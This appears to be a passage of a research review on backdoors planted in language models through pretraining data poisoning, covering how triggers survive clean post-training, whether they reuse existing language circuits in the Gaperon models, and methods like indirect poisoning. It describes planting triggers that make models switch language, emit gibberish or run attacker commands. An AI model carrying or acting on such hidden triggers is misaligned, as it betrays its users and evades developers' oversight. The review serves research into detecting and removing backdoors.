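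The backdoor's unchanged behaviour through DPO is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. Based on the published settings, SFT made roughly 11,000 weight updates at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while DPO made about 220 at 0.000001. The DPO data also concerned the safety of conversational answers, which has little to do with running commands. Almost any behaviour, whatever its mechanism, might survive such a stage unchanged. Reinforcement learning used a higher learning rate than DPO, but only 200 different tasks.

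The way the poisoned documents were written affected the backdoor's survival far more than DPO did. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, as though describing how a system works, with documents that show an agent obeying it in a chat. After the same post-training, the backdoor from the prose documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for the chat documents. They suggest that the prose backdoor survives because it is learned as something more like a belief, which clean conversations never contradict, whereas chat demonstrations teach a pattern of response that clean conversations easily overwrite.

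This is plausible, but the demonstrations may have taught the base models little in the first place, since the base models trained on them showed essentially none of the behaviour. The same difficulty arises with jailbreaking. Distinguishing weak learning from later erasure would require a measure of the backdoor that works before the model has learned to chat.

### Wearing a backdoor down with clean data

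A language switch doesn't have this problem, since researchers can measure it in a base model. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia checkpoint at 142,000 steps, trained it on five batches of poisoned text and then continued with clean text for the little under a thousand steps left in the original schedule. ASR fell slowly, in a roughly logarithmic curve. On such a curve, ASR drops about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000. Near-trigger accuracy recovered much faster than ASR fell, so clean text corrected the response to similar phrases long before it greatly weakened the response to the trigger itself.

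The backdoor may decay slowly partly because the learning rate in Pythia's schedule is at its lowest by then. Small updates erase little of what a model has learned, so the backdoor might have faded faster if the same clean text had come earlier in pretraining.

Souly and colleagues also tested persistence from the halfway checkpoint, using three backdoors that differed in how densely and how often the poison appeared in the batches. All three started with an ASR of nearly 100% and decayed at different speeds over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. One dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so neither was simply more durable. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which way of mixing in the poison makes a backdoor last. The result shows that two backdoors with the same trigger, behaviour and initial ASR can differ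 internally in some way that ordinary tests miss.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Since German output stood in for harmful output in these experiments, Souly and colleagues built a "simulated alignment" dataset of 2,000 German questions with English answers. Training Pythia on this dataset for 250 updates removed the switch almost completely, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction tuning. They also used the dataset on two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the switch through fine-tuning with 90 and 180 poisoned examples. About 100 alignment examples cut the ASR of these models to below 30%, but not to zero.

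Pythia's backdoor, which the model learned by updating all its weights, weakened more than GPT-3.5-turbo's, although Pythia was also trained on up to twice as many alignment examples. The researchers point out that OpenAI's service probably fine-tunes through a small set of added weights, so GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor may have occupied relatively few weights. One might therefore have expected it to be easier to remove than a backdoor learned in pretraining.

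The backdoor may still have been there. The alignment data taught the models to answer in English even when everything in the prompt called for German. A model can learn that by suppressing German at the output, and its ASR will then be near zero even if it detects the trigger as well as before. Pythia's instruction tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and the paper's description suggests that the alignment stage did too. If so, all the weights that produced the backdoor were still in the model, the add-on counteracted them, and deleting the add-on would bring the backdoor back.

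Several tests could help distinguish whether later training removes the backdoor or only suppresses it. Researchers could ask the aligned model, in English, for an answer in German. If it can no longer comply, the training has suppressed German in general. They could also compare the model's activations after the real trigger with those after a fake one. Finally, they could count how many new poisoned examples it takes to restore the switch, and compare this with the number it takes to create the switch in an unpoisoned model.

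### Why survival doesn't identify the mechanism

These results might suggest that pretraining embeds a backdoor more deeply than fine-tuning does, and some studies in which fine-tuned backdoors weakened seem to support this. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three coding agents to take a harmful action when a certain comment appeared in the code. All three did so on every triggered prompt. After 3,000 updates of clean SFT, the rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by at most one percentage point. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that SFT had planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter model stopped working after clean DPO. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers,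 gave overlapping scores to answers with and without the trigger.

But the fine-tuned backdoors in Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, did survive safety training. The pretraining and fine-tuning studies also differ in nearly everything besides when the backdoor was planted. Zhang's models were trained on 100 million tokens of poison, while Zhan's agents were trained on 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples. Zhan's clean SFT data consisted of successful coding sessions, the kind of context in which the trigger had appeared, so it trained the agents to take the normal action instead of the planted one. Zhang's clean conversations did much less to discourage gibberish, which ordinary prompts don't elicit.

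Even a fair comparison would leave the mechanism open, because entanglement and plain neglect both predict survival. Take neglect first, and suppose that a unit in one MLP responds to the trigger and is silent on all other text. When the model trains on a clean document, the gradient for each of the unit's outgoing weights (the adjustment that the document calls for) is

gradient = unit's activation × error signal = 0 × error signal = 0

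If a unit is perfectly silent during clean training, the gradient leaves its weights unchanged, however long the training lasts. In practice, units are seldom perfectly silent, so the gradient would be tiny instead of zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every update, would also shrink an idle unit's weights, but very slowly. At the values Hu and colleagues used at the end of pretraining, 1,000 updates would shrink a weight by 0.1%, and they switched weight decay off in SFT and DPO.

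An entangled backdoor survives for the opposite reason. If the trigger works through components that also produce ordinary French, clean French text activates them all the time, and damaging them makes the model worse at predicting that text. Training therefore preserves these components, along with the backdoor that depends on them.

Entanglement protects a backdoor only if later training data exercises the shared behaviour, so a post-training set entirely in English would do little to maintain components for French. If later training discourages the shared behaviour, entanglement makes the backdoor easier to remove. Souly's simulated alignment may be an example. As described, its data paired German questions with English answers and did not involve the trigger, yet the model stopped responding to the trigger. The training must therefore have changed something that ordinary and triggered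 German answers share, possibly only the output step, which both must use.

ASR decayed slowly under clean pretraining. It should have stayed nearly flat if clean text never updated the backdoor's weights, so clean text was updating at least some of them. The parts of the backdoor that it updates may wear away early while the rest remain, but a curve of this shape could have other causes.

Researchers already use entanglement to explain why backdoors persist. Lasnier and colleagues found that language-switching triggers activate many of the attention heads that normally encode the output language, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites this as a possible reason why the backdoors in Sleeper Agents were so hard to remove. The explanation may be right, but the Sleeper Agents backdoors came from fine-tuning and had nothing to do with switching languages, so the overlap found in Lasnier and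 colleagues' models doesn't show why those backdoors persisted.

### Measurements that could tell the explanations apart

Zhan and colleagues provide part of what is needed. They start from a standard approximation for the effect of one small clean update on the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the planted behaviour:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

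The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The clean update strengthens the backdoor if the sum is positive and weakens it if the sum is negative. The researchers compared variants of a backdoored model and found that those with a stronger initial backdoor, or with gradients that were more compatible in this sense, kept a higher ASR after SFT.

A sum of zero is ambiguous, however. Imagine a model with two weights:

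- If the backdoor gradient is (3, 0) and the clean gradient is (0, 2), the sum is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Clean training never touches the weight that the backdoor depends on.
- If the backdoor gradient is (3, 2) and the clean gradient is (2, −3), the sum is 6 − 6 = 0. Clean training changes both of the backdoor's weights, and the effects cancel out.

The sum is the same for a neglected backdoor and for one that shares all its weights with normal behaviour. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the size of the clean gradient on the backdoor's own weights. The sum can also be misleading when a model already produces the planted behaviour with near certainty. The backdoor loss and its gradient are then close to zero, which makes the sum small regardless of any sharing. Measuring the effect on a logit difference instead of the loss would largely avoid this problem.

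The most direct test is to run the ablation test for entanglement on a poisoned model before later training. If disabling the backdoor's components leaves the model's ordinary French intact, neglect becomes the more likely reason for any survival. Running the later training data through the unablated model would then show whether the data activates those components and how large the gradients on their weights are. If the backdoor is neglected, the activations and gradients should be close to zero, and the weights should barely change during training.

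Testing whether a backdoor's internal mechanism survives later training requires a known trigger and checkpoints from before and after that training. The persistence tests by Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues had the trigger and the checkpoints but measured only the models' outputs.

Different parts of a single backdoor may also survive clean training for different reasons. The components that recognise a Latin phrase could be inactive on all clean text, while those that turn the resulting signal into French are active on every French document. Clean training would then leave the trigger detector alone because nothing activates it, and maintain the French components because the model uses them for ordinary French. Ablating both at once would damage the model's French and make the whole backdoor look entangled with normal abilities, even though a defender could safely remove the detector.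 The test therefore has to ablate the two sets of components separately.

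## Which pretraining-poisoned models can researchers open up?

The main studies of how pretraining backdoors work internally all use one model family, Gaperon, because few other models are suitable for activation patching. The method requires access to the weights and the exact trigger, which normally only the people who planted it can supply. Researchers must also be able to measure the planted behaviour as a number, ideally at a single token position. Commercial models are usually unsuitable because their weights aren't available. If an outsider has secretly poisoned an open model, researchers can download the weights but don't know the trigger.

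Pretraining is also expensive. ALMAnaCH, the team at the French research institute Inria that built the Gaperon family, reports that training its main 8-billion-parameter model, *Gaperon-1125-8B*, took about 164,000 GPU hours, or 27 days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. A smaller experiment needs much less computation, which grows roughly with parameters times tokens. Each of the 4-billion-parameter agents that Hu and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens would need about an eightieth as much, or about 2,000 GPU hours on the same hardware.

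Cost is therefore only part of the explanation. Kulumba and colleagues point out that planting a harmful trigger for research raises ethical problems, because such triggers can degrade a model's behaviour on prompts that don't contain them. Developers who release a model for others to build on also have little reason to spend computing time sabotaging it. And harmful output is harder to score than a change of language.

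### What Gaperon's developers planted

Gaperon avoids most of these problems because its developers planted harmless backdoors in it themselves and announced them. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes two triggers of three Latin words each, one that switches the model from English to French and one that switches it from English to German. The developers scattered 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger through a corpus of trillions of tokens so that the model trains on each sample exactly once.

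Gaperon's poisoned data came from the UK AI Security Institute, through a collaboration with Alexandra Souly and two co-authors of her study of 250-document backdoors. Gaperon's language-switching backdoor is therefore related to the one Souly's team planted in Pythia, and matching results from the two are weaker evidence than matching results from independently designed backdoors.

To test the triggers, Godey and colleagues took 1,000 documents from a newer release of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, so that none could have appeared in training. They counted how often each model switched to the right language. The table gives the triggers' success rates, along with the spacing of the poison and the tokens per parameter, both calculated from the size of each training run.

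| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | One poisoned sample per trigger every | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 117 million tokens | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 156 million tokens | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 83 | 78 million tokens | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Godey and colleagues conclude that success rises with model size. The smallest model clearly does worse than the other two. The French trigger failed on 88 documents in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 11 in the 8-billion one, even though the larger model's poison was more diluted. The 24-billion model succeeded on only four more documents out of 1,000 than the 8-billion one, which could be chance.

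Gaperon's triggers work at 500 and even 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 40 in Souly's models trained from scratch, so heavy training on clean text does not by itself prevent a backdoor of this strength. The model with the most tokens per parameter has the weakest triggers, which may be because a very large corpus relative to model size makes poisoning harder. But it is also the smallest model, and three runs are too few to tell whether size or the tokens-per-parameter ratio explains the difference.

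The poison probably makes up between 0.0025% and 0.005% of the training tokens, depending on the model, but the published figures are ambiguous. Godey and colleagues list 0.000025 for the 8-billion-parameter model under a heading for percentages. Read as a percentage, that is 1 million tokens, or about 20 for each of the 51,200 samples. The French trigger alone takes up nine tokens, which leaves too little room for a passage and its continuation. Read as a fraction, it is 100 million tokens, or about 2,000 per sample, which is a normal length for a document. The figures for the other two model sizes give the same totals.

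Besides the success rate, evaluating a language switch also requires measuring how often the model switches without a trigger and how often it switches with a similar but wrong one. Godey and colleagues don't report either rate. Kulumba and colleagues partly provide the second for the 8-billion-parameter model and its French trigger. When they rearranged the trigger's three Latin words, four of the five wrong orders still produced French about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. If these rearrangements count as wrong triggers, near-trigger accuracy is about 4% for most of them.

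### Which version, and what happens after instruction tuning

Gaperon comes in several variants at each size. Young is the earlier model, trained mostly on text chosen for its quality. Pepper continues from Young with much more instruction-like data, and Garlic continues from an intermediate Pepper checkpoint with the test questions of standard benchmarks mixed in. Godey and colleagues report one pair of success rates per size, with no breakdown by variant. The token totals in their table match full training through the end of the Pepper phase, which suggests the rates are for the Pepper models.

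They give no rate for any instruction-tuned model either. The description of the 8-billion-parameter chat version, ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon-1125-8B-SFT*, includes a warning that it inherits the poisoning from its base model, but this describes the model's origin and doesn't show that the triggers still work. Its fine-tuning took 7,364 weight updates on batches of 64 examples, at a peak learning rate of 0.00003. That is a substantial amount of clean training, at a learning rate similar to that used in the SFT of Hu's agents.

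The pair would be good for testing whether later training removes a backdoor or only suppresses it. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could patch the same components before and after fine-tuning without training anything.

### The invented facts

Gaperon's corpus also contains a second kind of harmless poison, 130 entries about fictional people, things and relationships. Godey and colleagues took them from earlier research on how models acquire facts during pretraining. They report no results for these entries, which they reserve for later work on misinformation and memorisation.

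The invented facts have no trigger, so they aren't a backdoor, but they could serve as a control. A fact and a trigger are both rare associations that the model learned from a few documents in the same corpus. If both rely on similar mechanisms, some features that seem specific to backdoors may be common to how models store any rare association.

(The model descriptions and the paper's introduction speak of three kinds of poisoning, while the section on poisoning describes two. Counting the French and German triggers separately would make three, but nothing in the paper confirms this.)

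### A hundred times the minimum dose

Each of Gaperon's triggers has about 100 times as many poisoned samples as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish-producing backdoor. The difference in density is smaller because Gaperon's corpus is so large. Poisoned samples for each trigger were nearly seven times as frequent in the training data of its 8-billion-parameter model as in that of Souly's 13-billion-parameter model.

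The 250-document figure is also not the fairest comparison, since producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than switching languages. Gaperon was trained on about six times as many poisoned texts as the 4,096 used to teach Pythia to switch languages. However, fewer texts might be enough when they are scattered through training instead of concentrated in dense batches, as Pythia's were.

Either way, Gaperon's backdoors have probably had far more training than an attacker would need to provide. The extra samples might spread the backdoor over more components, since each update can involve any part of the network that helps. A minimally poisoned model would then have a simpler backdoor that is easier to remove. But the extra samples might also let the model develop components dedicated to the trigger, in which case minimal poisoning would produce a cruder backdoor that relies more on existing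 components. Success rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, because equally successful backdoors can differ internally, as Souly's persistence tests on Pythia suggested.

Early checkpoints from Gaperon's training offer a way to check this. If the poison is evenly spread, the 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on about 256 samples of each trigger after 40 billion tokens, or 1% of its training. A checkpoint from that point is therefore a lightly poisoned model, and a series of early checkpoints would show the backdoor forming. But such a model has been trained on only five tokens per parameter and is still learning French, so differences from the finished model might reflect its shorter training rather than the smaller amount of poison. Godey and colleagues had not published the intermediate checkpoints when they released the models in October 2025. In the conference version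 of the paper nine months later, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2026) include checkpoints among the materials they release.

### A behaviour the model already has

About 34% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training tokens come from French sources, so its French trigger only has to teach it when to use an ability it already exercises regularly. The backdoor is therefore likely to share some components with ordinary language processing. Lasnier and colleagues find that the triggers use attention heads that also encode the output language, but this result may reflect language switching as much as pretraining. A backdoor that produces something new to the model, such as a command with an attacker's web address, has no existing component to reuse for the address itself.

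The German trigger is of limited use as a contrast because the corpus contains hardly any German. Godey and colleagues' breakdown of the training data assigns every token to English, French or code, so any German the model saw outside the poison is unlabelled within those sources. Kulumba and colleagues call the amount minimal. Their experiments with the German trigger gave inconsistent results, and they report only the French ones, so theirs, the more detailed of the two circuit studies, covers one trigger in one model.

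### The missing twins

Every Gaperon model contains the poison, so researchers have no clean version to compare it with. Working inside a single poisoned model does help locate the backdoor, as Lasnier and colleagues argue, because comparing two networks mixes up the trigger's circuitry with everything else that poisoning changed. But a clean version would help show whether the components that the trigger uses would have developed the same way without it. In a poisoned model alone, a head used for both French and the trigger could be an ordinary language head that the trigger took over, or one that the poison helped to shape. Training a clean 8-billion-parameter model would take another 164,000 GPU hours.

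Gaperon also has no counterpart with a backdoor added by fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune a new trigger phrase into one of the existing models, but that model already has an internal mechanism for producing French in response to Latin words, and the new trigger might activate the same mechanism.

Pythia's clean public checkpoints are a partial substitute. Planting the switch in one takes so little training that any group with modest hardware can do it, and the original checkpoint serves as the clean version for comparison. However, the poisoned data is concentrated in a short burst late in training, so the procedure is much closer to fine-tuning than Gaperon's, which scattered the poisoned samples through training.

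### Other candidates

Lasnier and colleagues name one other open family, Apertus (2025), as having harmless language-switching triggers from pretraining. They chose Gaperon because its triggers have high success rates, and their main text gives no trigger phrase or success rate for Apertus. If Apertus's triggers work well enough to measure, which no one has yet confirmed, it is the obvious family for checking whether the circuits found in Gaperon also occur elsewhere. The open Hubble models were also trained on deliberately inserted text, but it consists of passages to memorise, with no trigger.

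Hu's agents would give researchers much of what Gaperon lacks. The planted behaviour is new to the model, and at each of three sizes there is an unpoisoned model trained in the same way. The file-path trigger is also convenient for patching because it does not depend on particular paths. After SFT, the trigger worked in the 4-billion-parameter agents on 92.0% of prompts with paths that had never appeared in the poison, against 92.2% with paths that had. A researcher could replace the company's name in the path with another of the same length in tokens and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Hu and colleagues have made their code public, so a group without access to the trained weights could rebuild a poisoned model and its unpoisoned counterpart with two pretraining runs.

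The poisoned documents in all these cases contain the planted association in some form, but documents that don't contain it can also plant it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. They used gradient-based optimisation to craft other texts that would teach the model this behaviour during training. The crafted texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, about the same share as Gaperon's poison, and did not lower the models' benchmark scores. The method is meant to help dataset owners detect use of their data. An owner can query a suspect model with the secret prompt, and the right response shows that the model trained on the data, because the probability of such a match by chance is below 10⁻⁵⁵.

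The circuit studies of Gaperon don't cover backdoors planted by indirect poisoning, and their results give little basis for predicting how these backdoors work. In Gaperon, training can link a phrase in the training data to a language the model can already produce. With indirect poisoning, the secret prompt never appears in the training data and the response is an arbitrary sequence, so whatever detects the prompt must be a by-product of learning to predict other text. The standard methods should still apply, because whoever crafted the poison knows the prompt and the response and can measure the response's probability directly.

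## Do pretraining triggers use the attention heads that already control language?

In the Gaperon models, triggers partly use the attention heads that already control language. Three to six of the ten heads that contribute most to a triggered language switch are also among the ten that contribute most when the model continues ordinary text in that language. Lasnier and colleagues, who measured this overlap, conclude that triggers "hijack" existing language circuits, meaning that they redirect components the model already has instead of working through a separate module. Their data support the narrower claim that triggered switching and ordinary continuation share some late heads. Whether the backdoor depends on those heads is clear only for German.

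The study appeared in February 2026 and claims to be the first mechanistic analysis of language-switching backdoors. A revised version added the tests of whether the shared heads matter.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Lasnier and colleagues ranked every attention head twice, once for the trigger and once for ordinary language. They took 1,000 English web passages newer than Gaperon's training data and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

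For the French trigger, the clean run is an English context followed by the real trigger, and the corrupted run is an English context followed by one of the ten fake triggers. For ordinary French there is no trigger at all. The clean run has a French context and the corrupted run an English one. The score for a head is the same in both experiments:

score = log-probability of the first French token with the head patched − log-probability of that token without the patch

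If patching a head into the corrupted run raises the token's probability from 2% to 4%, the head scores ln(0.04/0.02), or about 0.69.

The researchers patch in a head's average output over all the clean prompts, rather than the usual output from the matching clean prompt. Averaging over a thousand passages on different subjects removes most of what is particular to any one passage and leaves what the head adds whenever the trigger (or a French context) is present. This makes a patch less likely to supply the content of the sentence along with the language. But if a head's contribution depends on the topic, it will largely average out, and the head could miss the top ten even if the backdoor relies on it.

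The cut-off of ten came from inspecting the results, where at most ten heads stood out from the rest.

### Counting the overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two sets are by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten heads with x heads in common contain 20 − x different heads, so

J = x / (20 − x)

- 3 shared heads: 3/17 = 0.18
- 5 shared heads: 5/15 = 0.33
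- 6 shared heads: 6/14 = 0.43

An index of 0.43 sounds modest, but it means that more than half of each list is shared.

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads. If the ten heads on the second list were drawn at random, an average of 10 × 10/1,024, or about 0.1, would also be on the first list of ten. Three or more shared heads would come up about once in 13,000 draws, and five or more about once in 150 million.

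Across the three model sizes and two triggers, the index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.33 to 0.43, or five to six shared heads. (The first version of the paper put the top of the overall range at 0.66, which would be eight shared heads. The revised version lowers it to 0.43.)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two of the four languages share five to eight of their top ten heads, so the model seems to control its output language through one set of heads instead of a separate set for each language. This overlap is a more informative baseline than chance, and a trigger shares about as many heads with its language as the pairs of languages that overlap least share with each other. French overlaps least with the other languages, and Lasnier and colleagues suggest that training on so much French produced some heads specialised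 for it.

Italian and Spanish have no triggers in Gaperon but rely on many of the same heads, which suggests that the poisoning did not create these heads. Studies of unpoisoned models support this. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score on translation prompts in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and found that fewer than 1% of heads stood out for setting the target language. *Focusing on Language* (2025) describes heads that matter for one particular language, excluding those that matter for languages in general. Switching off the top 2% for a language made text in that language harder for the model to predict than switching off random heads did.

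The table gives the findings of Lasnier and colleagues that differ by model size.

| Model size | Top-ten heads shared by the French and German triggers | Where the trigger is recognised | Effect of removing shared heads on German | Effect on French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 (index 0.18) | Early layers for French, a two-stage process for German | Large | Noticeable |
| 8 billion | 5 (0.33) | First 7.5–12.5% of depth | Smaller | Near zero |
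| 24 billion | 6 (0.43) | First 4–7 layers | Large | Near zero |

Lasnier and colleagues interpret the rising overlap between the two triggers as a sign that larger models consolidate trigger processing into shared components. The evidence for this trend is thin because they tested only one model per size, and the overlap differs by a single head between the two largest models. They also describe the French results for the smallest model as very noisy. Using sparse autoencoders, Antoun and colleagues found a similar contrast between the smallest model, which had separate features for each trigger, and the 8-billion-parameter model, where some features responded to both. Their autoencoders did not train reliably on the 24-billion-parameter model, so they provide no second measurement of the trend at that size.

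### Whether the shared heads do the same work

A head can appear on both lists and still behave differently after a trigger than after ordinary text. To check for this, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and measured the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

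The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 for the same language, with one exception at 0.13, and closer to zero between French and German. The head's output therefore encodes the language, and the trigger usually pushes that output towards the correct language.

The closeness of the match varies widely. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 64% for a cosine of 0.80, 14% for 0.37 and 2% for 0.13. The two lowest cosines are both for French, 0.13 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the 8-billion-parameter model. So even in the best-matched head of the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the average response to the French trigger points in a different direction from the response to French text. The comparison covers only one head per model, so the other shared heads may match less well.

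As a more direct test, Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads cumulatively and measured the rise in perplexity on target-language text, both after an English context with the trigger and after an ordinary context in the target language. For German, perplexity rose in both situations at every model size. These heads therefore support both the German backdoor and ordinary German, as one would expect from entanglement. The effect was much larger in the smallest and largest models than in the middle one, and the researchers have no clear explanation why.

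For French, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models redundant pathways for controlling French, letting other heads compensate for the removed ones.

That is plausible, since transformers are known to contain backup components, but it makes the hijacking claim weaker for French than for German. The larger models still predict French well after the trigger when the shared heads are removed, so the backdoor doesn't need them. Other heads for ordinary French could be taking over, or heads that serve only the trigger. The ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it removed only heads that were on both lists. In the 8-billion-parameter model, four or five of each trigger's top ten heads are missing from the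 corresponding language list. Removing only those heads would show whether the backdoor has components of its own.

Perplexity may also hide some of the damage. Once a continuation contains a few French words, the model can predict more French from them, even without the trigger. Suppose ablation cuts the probability of only the first token in a 40-token continuation, by a factor of about 7. That adds about 2 to that token's loss and 2/40 = 0.05 to the average, so perplexity rises by only about 5%. Counting how often the model still switches to French would show such an effect much more clearly. The German results show that perplexity can detect damage, but a model with little German may need these heads throughout the continuation, not just at the switch.

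The best evidence of entanglement in this study comes from German, but Kulumba and colleagues report results only for French. The two studies therefore confirm each other less directly than their common subject suggests.

### Recognition happens before most of these heads

Lasnier and colleagues also looked for where in the network the model has recognised the trigger. They patched each trigger position layer by layer, using activations from individual prompts instead of averages. Across the models, the vector at the last trigger token seemed to carry the full signal between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this happened at about the fourth of 32 layers.

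The German trigger in the smallest model behaves differently. Its signal first forms at the end of the first Latin word, then moves to the last trigger token around layer 12. The researchers suspect that an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it, is responsible. The 24-billion-parameter model is deeper, but recognition still takes only its first four to seven layers. The researchers suggest that recognition may always happen in the first few layers instead of at a fixed fraction of depth.

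By contrast, the highest-scoring trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are mostly in the upper third of the network. Two that the French and German triggers share are in layers 17 and 27. The model has already recognised the trigger by then, so these heads must be responding to the result of that recognition, which makes the name "trigger heads" slightly misleading. The heads that recognise the trigger are unlikely to rank in the top ten, since Kulumba and colleagues found that no early head accounts for more than about 3% of the French switch.

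The overlap therefore concerns how the model acts on the trigger. It doesn't show whether the early heads that assemble the Latin words from their tokens also do ordinary work, such as assembling other rare words.

### How much overlap would there be anyway?

Some overlap is built in because both rankings use the same score. A head scores well if its average output makes French words more probable, whatever caused that output. A backdoor could use entirely separate components up to layer 25, then make the residual stream resemble that of a French text. Any later head that normally promotes French would respond and appear on both lists. A backdoor that used the ordinary language heads from the start could produce the same overlap.

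The two processes unavoidably share components at the output, but the sharing begins at least a few layers earlier. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the head that overlaps most between the two processes is in layer 27.

The comparison with chance is less impressive than its odds suggest. It treats all 1,024 heads as equally likely to appear on either list, but heads are not interchangeable. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out from the weights of six models which heads map one word to a related one, such as a country to its capital or an English word to its French translation. These heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. If only some of Gaperon's heads can noticeably raise the probability of a particular next word, both lists come from that smaller pool, and the expected number of shared heads is

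expected overlap = 10 × 10 / size of the pool

With a pool of 100 heads, the average overlap is one head, and the chance of sharing five or more is about 1 in 1,500. With a pool of 30, the average is 3.3 and the chance is about 1 in 6. With a pool of 20, the average is five. Nobody has measured the size of this pool in Gaperon, so the quoted odds depend on the assumption that it includes every head.

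Shared heads may also occur in groups. In Llama 3.1, each group of heads has some weights in common, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often perform the same or similar operations. Gaperon's architecture is based on Llama's. If its heads are grouped in the same way, one group that promotes French could account for several shared heads, and a high count would be less surprising than the calculation suggests.

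Pairs of ordinary tasks offer a better comparison than random lists. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 models, naming the person who receives something in a sentence and giving the colour of an object from a list. In GPT-2 Large, five of the top ten heads were the same for both tasks, and all five copy a word from the prompt into the output. This overlap gives an index of 0.33, the same as the lower figure for Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, even though neither task involves a backdoor. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the two lists had no heads in common, although several heads on the first list performed the same copying role in both tasks.

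An overlap of five heads can therefore arise without a hijack, though not between every pair of tasks. Merullo and colleagues also analysed fuller circuits in GPT-2 Medium, where the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads. A third task, completing a date range with a later year, shared only 4 of its 18 components with the colour task. Overlap in these models seems to reflect a step that the tasks have in common. For Gaperon, the obvious candidate is "write in French from here on", which fits the results of Lasnier and colleagues but leaves open how much else the trigger and ordinary French have in common.

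*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one scoring method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56, and disabling another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as disabling its own. Most of this overlap probably comes from MLPs. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, so 0.56 is too high a baseline for lists of heads alone.

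When Li and Subramani used two scoring methods on the same task, the resulting circuits had an overlap index of only 0.23, lower than for two different tasks under a single method. The scoring method can thus shape a circuit as much as the task does, and Lasnier and colleagues used one score for both of their lists. Li and Subramani also found that circuits built from individual MLP units were much more specific to their tasks. Two processes may use different parts of a component they share, so overlap between heads doesn't rule out some separation within them. The high cosine similarities for German are evidence against much separation, while the low ones for French are more consistent with it.

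An overlap index can defensibly be described as large or small, depending on how much overlap one expects. The backdoor study describes an index of 0.18 as substantial overlap. *Translation Heads*, which has the same lead author, reports an index of 0.13 between the heads for choosing a language and those for preserving meaning in a Gemma model, and calls them "mostly disjoint". Each list contains the top 5% of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 51, so the two lists share roughly 12 heads, while random lists would share two or three.

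### What remains unmeasured

The overlap can't be attributed to pretraining because there is no fine-tuned backdoor to compare it with. There is some reason to expect a fine-tuned language switch to use the same heads. *Translation Heads* added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads that set the language, and of a similar number that preserve meaning, to models given no instruction to translate. The models then translated about as well as when they were told to. If setting a few existing heads is enough to choose the output language, a short fine-tuning run could learn to do so too, and the overlap might be as high or higher. Running the same two rankings on a model with a fine-tuned switch would settle this.

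Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only language switches in one model family, with two triggers and four languages that all use the Latin script. They call the top-ten cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and a different cut-off might change the overlap. The Jaccard index also doesn't account for the size of each head's effect, so a head that dominates the triggered switch counts as shared even if it barely makes the top ten for ordinary French.

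They also caution that the heads they identified may be necessary but not sufficient. Their French results at the two larger model sizes suggest the reverse, because adding the heads' outputs promotes French but removing the heads does little harm.

Antoun and colleagues tried to check the result in a second model family, Apertus, but in early tests the released models did not respond reliably to the German trigger. They think the poison may have been too sparse, since it consisted of 50 conversations, each repeated twice.

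## How does the trigger's signal reach the output?

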